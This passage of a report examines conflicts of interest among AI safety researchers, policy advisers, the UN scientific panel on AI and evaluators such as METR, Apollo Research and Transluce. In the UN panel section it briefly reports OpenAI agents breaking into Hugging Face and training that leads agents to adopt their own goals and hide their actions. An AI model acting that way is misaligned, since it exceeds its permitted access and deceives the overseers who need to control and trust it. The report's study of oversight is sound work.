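The most thorough comparison of declared and actual ties comes from the neighbouring field of social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, published in January 2026 by Joseph Bak-Coleman and three colleagues, covers 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals such as *Nature Communications*.

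The team looked for years in which each author had been employed or funded by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had published with one of these companies' employees. It used OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand against other sources. A tie counted as disclosable if it fell within the journal's look-back period.

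| Articles | Share |
|---|---|
| With a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| With competing interests declared | 13% |
| With an industry tie identifiable anywhere in the article | 20% |
| With a disclosable tie in public records | 49% |

The 95 percent interval for the last figure is 43 to 55 percent. Of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a disclosable tie. The disclosure rate did not clearly improve over time.

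Half the articles had ties, but only 21 percent of the authors did. The figures are compatible because one author with a tie is enough to count an article. If 21 percent of researchers have ties, a group of three picked at random has a 51 percent chance of including at least one researcher with a tie. The ties were also very unevenly spread. When the team added up the years in which each company had funded or worked with each author, a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the total. Authors with six or more articles in the collection almost always had a tie.

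Prominent researchers also edit and review other people's work. The team identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the articles. A third had an industry tie, and the published articles disclosed none of these ties. Editors with industry ties had handled articles by their current or recent co-authors in 11 percent of cases, while the team found no such cases among the other editors. Of 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30 percent had recent industry ties, though they may have told the editors privately.

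The team combined these figures to estimate how much of the literature was independent. Authors or editors had known ties in 194 of the 295 articles. For the other 101, the team assumed two anonymous reviewers each and used the rate of ties among named reviewers to estimate the chance that at least one had a tie. It concluded that about 80 percent of the articles had an industry link through an author, editor or reviewer. Arithmetic with the published figures gives 83 percent, which is within the study's range of 74 to 85. The team's estimate is the least certain of the results because reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical.

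The study's team sorted articles into five clusters according to the sources they cited in common. Industry ties were more common than expected in work on misinformation, less common than expected in work on how platforms operate, and about as common as expected in work on mental health, social networks and political behaviour. Articles on misinformation received about half as many citations each as those on platforms, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two subjects had similar citation totals.

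### How far to trust the 49 percent

The definition of a tie is broad. A Google grant counts even if the article is about Twitter, and so does co-writing a paper with a Microsoft employee. Such collaborations were the most common kind of tie, but Springer Nature's policy doesn't clearly require authors to declare them. It lists funding, jobs and shares, then adds a general request to declare professional interests and personal relationships. Some authors who appear to have broken the rules may have read them differently.

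Other features of the study make the figure too low. It covers only four companies, and public records rarely show consulting, shares or unrestricted gifts. When the team compared the records with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Outsiders can't count the ties again under a narrower definition because the team has not released its data, which would identify individuals.

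The study measures only association. Companies may seek out researchers who are already famous, and may support people who already preferred to study users rather than platforms. The study does not show that any finding was wrong.

Researchers who fail to disclose a conflict of interest are not necessarily being dishonest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers that named a company as a funder and then declared no competing interests. They suspect that researchers often see their industry ties as irrelevant to the work. This is plausible, since researchers trying to hide those ties would probably not have named the funder.

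### An equivalent count for AI safety

Nobody seems to have made such a count for AI safety papers. The 1,178 papers that Strauss and colleagues collected would be a good starting point, but they cover only five companies and six universities, so the sample would need papers from nonprofits too.

Researchers could draw 300 papers at random and look for any jobs, grants, fellowships, free computing power or special access to models that each author had in the 36 months before the paper appeared. They should include grants from foundations and donors that hold shares in AI companies, so that nonprofits face the same test as universities. Two people should classify each tie without seeing the paper's conclusions. If about half of all papers had ties, the share found in a sample of 300 would normally be within six percentage points of the true figure.

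The results should separate ties disclosed in a paper from those found only in other records. They should also give a separate figure for papers that test a model made by a company to which an author has a tie, because these conflicts matter most. Shareholdings are the hardest ties to find, since public records seldom show them. A confidential survey of authors would help, although people with large holdings might not answer.

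A preprint that omits a disclosure statement breaks no rule, so a count of missing statements would need to separate these omissions from breaches. The accepted papers from NeurIPS 2026 would be a cleaner test of compliance, since all of them must include a statement.

### How advisers and readers respond

Better compliance matters only if disclosure does some good. The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire is an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. Some participants, the clients, guessed the value of a jar of coins after seeing it briefly from a distance. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jar closely and suggest a value. Some advisers earned more when the client's guess was accurate. The rest earned more when the guess was high, and only some of their clients were told this.

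Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Clients who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than clients who had been told nothing. Hagendorff and Meding summarise the likely reason as a lightened conscience, meaning that advisers who have warned their clients feel freer to exaggerate. Advisers may also inflate their figures because they expect clients to discount them.

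Cain and his colleagues found similar effects in 2011 with estimates of house prices. But these were brief encounters between strangers, and the advisers had no reputation to protect. Researchers put their names to their papers, and other specialists can check some of what they write. Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on a conflict. In experiments that Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014, advisers who could avoid conflicts often did so when they had to disclose them, and they gave less biased advice. An academic may be able to avoid a conflict by turning down a consulting job, but a company employee paid partly in shares usually can't avoid one.

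Readers of research may react more strongly than the clients did. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding disclosure. Among the 269 who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when its trial was described as industry-funded as when it was described as funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The doctors also rated the industry trials as less rigorous, although the methods were the same.

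The doctors marked down strong industry trials as much as weak ones. Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the journal that published the study, objected that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data. He is right about rigour, since a funder's name does not change how a trial was run. But Oostrom's work on psychiatric drugs suggests that most of the sponsorship effect comes from unpublished trials, which a reader can't detect by inspecting a good published one. So some discount is reasonable even for careful work. Readers can't work out from a funding statement how large that discount should be, which may be why the clients discounted too little and the doctors treated every industry trial alike.

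### Making a statement useful

Specific disclosure statements are easier to use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and names the recommendations that could expand the market for those services. This shows readers which parts of the argument to check first. The checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers computing power, access to models, shares in AI companies and relatives who work there, "regardless of whether or not you believe they impacted the research". This wording makes it harder for authors to leave out a tie because they consider it irrelevant. The paper's own answer even includes the roughly $70 that a Swiss public grant paid for access to models.

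Requiring too much disclosure can cause problems. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender present an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure of industry ties, partly because AI companies now fund work on ethics. (Cailin O'Connor also co-wrote the social media study.) Two philosophers with industry ties accepted the idea in the comments. One of them, Patrick Lin, signed the letter but doubted he could work out who had sponsored every conference trip he took in 20 years. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* supports the core of the proposal but argues that it goes too far in covering close friendships with company employees and papers already in print.

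Another commenter suggested a public register of interests, which would meet part of Lin's objection because a researcher could update one list and refer to it in every paper. Companies could also publish the names of the people they pay, as drug makers must for American doctors. Meta's research blog already names more than a thousand people the company has funded. Lists like this would let others check an author's statement without relying on the author's memory.

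A good disclosure statement for an AI safety paper would give the authors' shareholdings in broad bands, say whether a company supplied the model or computing power, and state whether anyone outside the team could block or edit the paper. Few readers would study every entry, but the record would still help researchers who measure funding effects. Lesser and colleagues had to exclude almost half of their nutrition articles from their comparison because those articles declared no funding, and a similar study of AI safety would lose many papers for the same reason.

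Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. A researcher who declares $5 million in shares still loses money if her findings lower the share price, and her readers still can't see which experiments she decided not to run.

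## Conflicts of interest in policy advice and testimony

A scientist can influence a law without publishing a paper, by testifying to a legislature, sitting on an advisory panel or working in a senator's office. Journal reviewers check none of this work, and a legislator who hears five minutes of testimony may vote before another expert notices a mistake in it. This work can also have much more direct financial effects than a paper. Anthropic is worth around $1 trillion, so a rule that lowered its value by 1 percent would cost its shareholders $10 billion.

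Governments also draw on a small pool of experts. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, sits on the EU's panel, and advises a British research fund and Canada's AI safety institute. If an expert in this position were biased, several governments could receive the same biased advice and mistake it for independent agreement.

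### What witnesses and advisers must declare

| Forum | What people must declare | Must it be published? |
|---|---|---|
| US House hearings | Money from governments in the past 36 months; leading roles in interested organisations | Yes |
| US Senate hearings | Nothing under the chamber's general rules | No |
| US advisory committees, independent experts | Personal financial interests | No |
| US advisory committees, representatives of a group | Usually nothing | No |
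| EU scientific panel | Relevant interests of any kind | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | Financial, professional and personal interests | No |

The U.S. House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to file a "Truth in Testimony" form. They must list any federal grants, federal contracts and payments from foreign governments related to the hearing that they or an organisation they represent received. A rule change described by Responsible Statecraft (2021) also requires them to say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject.

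The form doesn't require witnesses to disclose some large financial interests in AI. A professor would have to list a $50,000 federal grant for AI research but could leave out a $1 million grant from OpenAI. A nonprofit's director would have to name the nonprofit but not its private donors, even if they owned shares in AI companies. An engineer at Anthropic could testify without disclosing how many shares she holds.

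Compliance is also uneven. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, explains that witnesses report on themselves and each committee is responsible for enforcement. Reporters who compiled the forms from 2011 to 2018 found some mislabelled, filed under the wrong witness or updated long after the hearing, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Foreign influence*.

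The Senate has no equivalent form, so disclosure there depends largely on what senators ask. They can ask a witness follow-up questions after the hearing and add the answers to the record (Heitshusen, 2026, *Senate Committee Hearings*). In May 2023 a senator asked Sam Altman whether he made a lot of money, and Altman answered that he had no equity in OpenAI. He later said he had a tiny indirect stake through an old investment fund. The stake was probably too small to matter, but a written form that covered indirect holdings would have been more likely to reveal it.

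Federal advisory committees in the United States have stricter rules, at least for some members. The law requires a fair balance of viewpoints on each committee. Members who serve as independent experts normally give the government a confidential financial report. They can't work on particular matters that would affect their own finances or their employer's unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Members who represent an industry or another group are exempt from most of these rules. That is reasonable for someone whose job on the committee is to argue for her employer, as long as everyone treats her advice as advocacy.

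The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring experts on its scientific panel, which can alert regulators to dangerous models, to be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of interests. Before the panel existed, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties urged the European Commission to examine candidates carefully because AI companies had invested heavily in academia (*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, 2024). The independence requirement doesn't clearly exclude someone whose research depends on funding from a foundation with shares in a developer.

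The Commission also sought independent chairs for the groups that wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nearly a thousand participants, including the companies the code would cover, could comment on the drafts. The chairs decided which objections to accept, so their interests mattered more than any single participant's.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government commissioned, relies more on governments to choose suitable people. According to the report, thirty countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU could each nominate someone to advise the chair on its content. As chair, Bengio had authority over the report's scope and the choice of writers. Kahl describes a £720,000 contract that the government awarded without competition to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, to employ staff for the report. Officials assessed the conflicts of interest, as the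 law requires, but a minister told the House of Lords only that they had done so.

Bengio also advises Britain's Alignment Project, which gave LawZero, a nonprofit he founded and co-leads, up to £697,756 over 21 months. The government says the advisory board has no role in choosing grants, which is an important safeguard, but advisers can still influence which subjects a programme funds. The government was asked in the Lords what interests the advisers had declared and whether any had stood aside, but its answer addressed neither point. Kahl's broader concern is that each institution may check its own decision properly while nobody considers how the roles affect one another.

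### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 unpaid members. The resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest and to keep doing so if appointed. It doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it has no rule on recusal. The panel also began without the kind of procedural rules that cover conflicts of interest at the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

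On September 21, 2026, the panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It concluded that basic security practices had been overlooked and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do (United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)).

Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed" and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Acknowledging conflicts is not the same as admitting bias. Kahl reports that the UN had assessed members' declarations before nominating them and had agreed on precautions, including recusal, where necessary, so it may have known about the conflicts and dealt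 with them adequately.

Outsiders can't check this without the declarations. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had already complained, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, that the panel's first report contained none for individual members. The report listed the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They declared that Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published their article declared its own funding from the Omidyar Network.

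### Employment, grants and grants to employers

A tie to someone who financed OpenAI or Anthropic can be strong or very weak, and the public record allows a rough ranking.

Employment is the strongest kind of conflict of interest. The United Nations' web page *Panel Members* lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Microsoft is among OpenAI's largest shareholders, and Google and Salesforce have both invested in Anthropic, so three of the 40 members work for companies that financed one of these two developers. The page gives the members' employers but not those investments. At least four other members founded or co-founded businesses that work on AI.

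A grant to an organisation that a member leads is usually a weaker tie, but it can still matter a great deal. LawZero's early backers included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was also an early Anthropic investor. LawZero's future may depend partly on such donors. But "financed" can describe very different relationships. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, for instance, gave the donor no shares that could rise in value.

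A grant to a member's employer creates an even weaker tie. If one of these donors gave $2 million to a university with a $2 billion budget, a professor in another department might never hear of it. The tie would be much stronger if the grant paid for her own laboratory, so a useful declaration has to identify who controls the money.

These ties don't all favour the same conclusion about the Hugging Face break-in. Microsoft had a reason to want a mild verdict on OpenAI. An investor in Anthropic might welcome a competitor's embarrassment, but the panel's criticism of current training methods applies to Anthropic too. Bengio's most relevant interest is probably LawZero's work rather than his donors' shares. LawZero is developing an alternative to the AI agents that companies now build, and its work becomes more valuable if governments accept his view that the incident "raises serious questions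 about the way AI agents are currently trained". Bengio held similar views before he founded LawZero, and he may well be right, but readers should know about the connection.

Concerns about conflicts of interest extend beyond company money. Ukraine raised a potential conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia when the General Assembly appointed the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel's Russian member works for Sberbank, which the Russian state controls.

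### Fellows paid by outside donors

Donors can also pay for people who work inside government. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid AI fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to the risk of human extinction and away from present harms, and would encourage licensing rules that suited the leading AI companies. One of those companies was Anthropic, whose president was married to Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the funder did not choose where the fellows worked.

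That December, Bordelon reported that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were helping to pay for other AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association also said its funders did not control the programme. In a similar arrangement, Schmidt Futures, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, had indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office while Schmidt held large investments in AI (Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*).

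The replies address direct control better than they address selection. A funder that pays for fellows with a particular expertise increases the supply of advice based on it, even if it never contacts them again. But Congress has few technical experts of its own, and an office without a fellow may rely on lobbyists instead. House ethics guidance bars offices from giving such fellows duties that benefit their sponsor, other than by adding to the fellows' own knowledge. This rule is easy to apply to a sponsor's contract but much harder to apply to an AI safety bill that the sponsor favours.

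Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. More importantly, Anthropic's staff have promised money to charity, some of which could pay for similar posts. A fellow whose salary came from Anthropic shareholders would have a closer tie to the company than Horizon's fellows had in 2023. Congressional offices could publish the names of each fellow's sponsor and the sponsor's main donors, and keep fellows off bills that would noticeably affect those donors' wealth.

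### Experts with money on both sides of a bill

Experts with industry ties also argue against regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt open-source developers and academic research. She had also co-founded World Labs, an AI company whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. The bill would probably have had little direct effect on World Labs, because it mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Still, readers who knew Li only as a professor would have been unaware of a financial interest that might have affected her view.

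Dan Hendrycks, one of the best-known supporters of SB 1047, also had a conflict of interest. A sister organisation of his Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and he owned part of Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained customers if the bill became law. After critics pointed this out, he said he would give up his shares and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

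Legislators may also fail to mention such ties. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, invited academics to a discussion of AI to "bring some objectivity" to the subject. More than two-thirds had ties to large technology companies that he did not disclose, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. The project is part of the Campaign for Accountability, and Google once criticised that group's funding from Oracle. The figure does not measure how many of Khanna's guests opposed regulation.

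### Keeping the experts and limiting their influence

Excluding everyone with a tie to industry would remove much of the available expertise. On the UN panel, a ban on employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Sberbank would remove five people, and a ban on founders of AI businesses would remove at least four more. If the remaining 31 resembled the professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could trace, a ban on past company grants and awards would remove about 16 of them, leaving 15 of the original 40. This estimate is crude because those professors worked at four rich North American universities. But few of the people left would have seen how a frontier company trains its models.

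Publishing a declaration of interests is the least demanding alternative. Tucker and colleagues compare three approaches: the European Medicines Agency runs a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the UN's climate panel has a standing committee review confidential forms. They prefer a searchable public database for AI. An official account of how each conflict was handled would also help. For example, the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity has reported two cases in which it judged nominees' declared interests to be potential conflicts and did not select the nominees. However, the experiments on disclosure suggest that people who are told about a conflict may not discount the advice correctly.

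Recusal by topic keeps members out of decisions in which they have a conflict. For the brief on OpenAI, the panel could have questioned its members from Microsoft and Google DeepMind about how companies monitor agents, then written and approved the conclusions without them. Bengio could likewise recuse himself from any recommendation that governments fund the kind of system LawZero is building. Recusal works much less well for general questions. A proposal to require audits of all frontier models would affect every developer, so a strict rule would exclude all their staff from one of the panel's most important subjects. Recusal also doesn't help if a member has already influenced which topics the panel takes up.

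Balanced membership is meant for those general questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a core committee without direct ties to industry or government, advised by separate industry and civil society councils. It would have let each working group include up to three experts with industry ties. The UN instead allows no more than two members from any one organisation, which stops a single company from dominating the panel but could in principle let 20 companies fill all 40 seats. Balance can also produce vague compromises. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's first report smoothed over its members' disagreements, which makes it harder to see whether people with similar ties took the same side.

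The Oxford design seems the best basis for a scientific panel. It has all members publish declarations of interests and recuse themselves when a conclusion concerns their own employer, investments or main donor. Company experts could still explain their systems and publish a dissent, but they wouldn't vote on the conclusion. Hearings need a simpler remedy because witnesses only give evidence and legislators decide. Both chambers of Congress could require witnesses to list company grants, shares and major private donors from the past 36 months, with amounts in broad bands, at least a day before they testify. Legislators could then ask about those interests during the hearing.

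## Independence rules that evaluators and funders set for themselves

AI evaluators and their funders mostly write their own rules on conflicts of interest, whereas Congress and the UN decide what their experts must declare. Evaluators disagree about whether to take any money from the companies they test or those companies' staff.

### Who may pay an evaluator

METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out gifts made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, which should cover an employee who gives through a donor-advised fund. METR was once open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The present rule could cost METR a lot in donations, since Anthropic's employees have pledged roughly $20 billion to charity.

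METR accepts free tokens from AI companies. Gyges considers this a weak kind of independence because tokens are the main product those companies sell, and he thinks METR's are worth millions of dollars. The tokens are a benefit in kind, but METR can't pay salaries with them, so a company that withdrew them would hurt METR's research more than it would threaten METR's survival.

Apollo Research thinks companies should pay for evaluations of their systems. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should follow the model of established industries, and says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and apart from fees it takes no grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test. It also turns down work that would misrepresent its research. These rules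 stop a company from paying extra for a favourable report, but the company can still hire a different evaluator next time.

Transluce accepts donations from AI companies' staff and publishes the proportions. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, whose staff gave about five times as much as OpenAI's. The policy sensibly requires each evaluation to disclose money from the developer, its immediate competitors and their employees. However, it counts only donors who were employees when they gave, so the figures would omit an engineer who donated $1 million of Anthropic shares a few days after leaving the company.

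| Question | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies | Refuses it | Charges a market price | Allows it with disclosure; no paid evaluations by November 2026 |
| Gifts from company employees | Refuses them | Publishes no rule | Accepts them and publishes the share |
| Staff with a financial interest in the company | Mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Recuses them | Recuses them if the interest is significant, including a spouse's |

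METR's rule raises the least concern about conflicts of interest, but only an organisation with generous donors can afford it. If those donors stopped giving, METR might have to cut staff or adopt a policy more like Apollo's.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a common standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to the standard. Both organisations therefore helped to set the standard they now apply to themselves, although professions often write their own first rules.

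Under AEF-1, the company that supplies a system must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the system's evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. A checklist covers specific ties, such as a team member who also works for the company or a direct competitor.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, goes further, saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and that their funding should continue even if their report is unflattering. It names METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1, a checklist that evaluators fill in themselves. The letter calls for conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced",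 so the forum evidently considers the present arrangement inadequate.

The most detailed criticism comes from Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of undisclosed ties in social media research. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and 39 references without drawing on the large literature on conflicts of interest. One result is that the rule against control applies only to the company under test, not to its competitors. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator of Anthropic, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it.

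The gap is already relevant to Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and if it still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require disclosure but would not prevent the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with a tie to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

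### Friends, partners and housemates

Suppose an evaluator shares a flat with an Anthropic engineer who owns $5 million of the company's shares. Under Apollo's published rules, she could still assess Anthropic unless Apollo considered her to have a financial interest herself. Apollo says these rules are only some details of an internal policy, so it may handle such cases privately. Transluce automatically recuses evaluators over the holdings of a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant. The holdings of a flatmate or brother would not trigger automatic recusal, but the evaluator would have to report the potential conflict, and Transluce could then recuse her or have someone check her work.

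METR's policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), uses a broader test. Staff write down the full details of their potential conflicts and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This would probably cover the flatmate. It also avoids the National Academies' objection to "perceived" conflicts, because the imagined reader relies on facts rather than mere suspicion. The weakness is that METR's staff have to guess what the outsider would think, and people who see company employees every day may find those friendships too ordinary to mention.

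Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably require METR to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic altogether, given its acknowledged social ties and shared research centre. He adds that accountants' independence also depends on their managers, because a manager with close friends at the client controls the careers of the people doing the audit.

Before the criticism, METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because the work consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under confidentiality agreements. An organisation that says it is not an auditor can reasonably decline to follow some of the rules for auditors, but this defence became much weaker in September 2026, when Dario Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared the role to that of a bank supervisor.

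Gyges is persuasive about individuals but less so about METR as a whole. METR has about 35 employees, by his account, and its assessment of Anthropic needed the equivalent of two and a half, so it could probably have staffed the project with people who had never lived with or dated anyone at the company. It is harder to judge whether METR's managers have disqualifying ties, because METR acknowledges such ties only among "some METR staff", which could mean a few people or most of them.

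A fixed rule is possible even in a small community. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy for the Long Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, called for disclosure of any romantic or sexual relationship with a potential grantee that was current or had ended within the past year, and treated such a relationship as sufficient cause for recusal. The same draft held that relatively few conflicts should stop a grant or remove someone completely from a decision. Evaluators could adopt the relationship rule and extend it to housemates. A shared office is harder to address, since recusing one person does not remove the conflict. METR could move, but it would lose some informal contact with people who know how the companies work.

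### Evaluators who may want a job at the company

An evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing was in talks with the company about a job, according to Bak-Coleman. The AEF-1 question is only whether staff "simultaneously work" for the company, so METR answered "No" on the checklist. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. It would have been better to take the evaluator off the project, or at least off any judgement that Anthropic might dislike.

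The prospect of a job can give an evaluator a larger financial interest than owning shares does. Suppose Anthropic would give her equity worth $2 million more than her present employer could offer, and a harsh report would cut her chance of getting the job from 50 to 40 percent. Her expected loss from writing the report is $200,000, 40 times what the company researcher in the earlier example stood to lose on her shares. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, which reduces the temptation, but METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to offer.

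Past jobs matter too. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and received credit for work on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his recent job at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Neither case is evidence of bias. A former employee may feel loyalty or resentment toward the company, and may also know where to look for faults. But readers would want to know about such ties, and a four-year look-back like the one at *PNAS* would cover both men.

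People move between these organisations because few others do this work. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and worked for the funder Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Someone who offends a company may therefore also offend a future colleague, referee or funder.

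METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once signed a non-disparagement agreement. She does not recall its financial penalties affecting her decisions, but she thought the agreement probably had some effect because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word, so that companies would trust her with confidential information. She also wrote that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies with anyone beyond a few trusted people.

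The simplest reform would be to recuse evaluators as soon as they start discussing a job with the company they are assessing, and to add questions to AEF-1 about job talks and employment in the previous four years. A ban on joining the company for a year after an assessment would go further, but it would make recruitment harder, and California, where much of the field works, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from changing employers.

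### Coefficient Giving and its donors

Coefficient Giving has more detailed rules on personal ties than any of these evaluators has published. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of an internal document, requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relationships that could overlap with their work and to update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially.

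The organisation's lawyers review each list and recommend what to do. A mild conflict may only need to be disclosed to the grant's other approvers. For a stronger one, the lawyers can bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the case. They also consider whether a reasonable substitute is available. This was a constraint in November 2025, when each recusal from the technical safety team left two investigators to do the work.

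Staff must disclose gifts worth more than $50 and get approval before accepting outside pay. The policy discourages them from joining grantees' boards and suggests they act as board observers instead. An observer doesn't have a director's legal duty of loyalty to the grantee, but can become just as friendly with the people there. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The summary doesn't name those companies or say that staff must sell shares they already own. Grant investigators must include financial interests on their disclosure lists.

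These rules all apply to team members, and the summary does not mention the holdings of the main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who make the final decision on most grants. An investigator might have to disclose a friendship with an Anthropic engineer before recommending a grant to test Anthropic's models. But the policy requires nothing about the Anthropic stake, possibly worth billions of dollars, that the couple moved to an unnamed nonprofit.

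Evaluators' rules have a similar gap for donors with financial ties to AI companies. METR would refuse a $100 gift from a junior Anthropic engineer, but its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round. A large donor is more likely to influence METR than an engineer giving $100. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 also allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

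Money can also pass through several organisations. Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but says he can't prove it. The arrangement weakened Coefficient Giving's influence if RAND chose METR freely, but only obscured the source of the money if Coefficient Giving had already settled the choice. Evaluators could ask any funder that supplies more than 5 percent of their income to state where the money came from and to give its AI shareholdings in broad bands. They could then publish the answers and any refusals.

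### Enforcement and shared beliefs

Breaking one of these policies has few formal consequences. Coefficient Giving may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue, but that is an internal staff matter. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR would be the firm's client, but the firm would have less reason than METR's colleagues to overlook a friendship. The forum could also pick a few completed checklists at random each year and have an outsider compare them with the evaluators' employment and funding records.

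Voluntary rules make criticism much easier. Bak-Coleman could identify the evaluator's job talks because METR had disclosed them, and anyone can quote the 32 percent figure against Transluce because Transluce publishes it. Organisations with no policy escape this scrutiny, so a count of published conflicts would make the most open evaluators look the worst.

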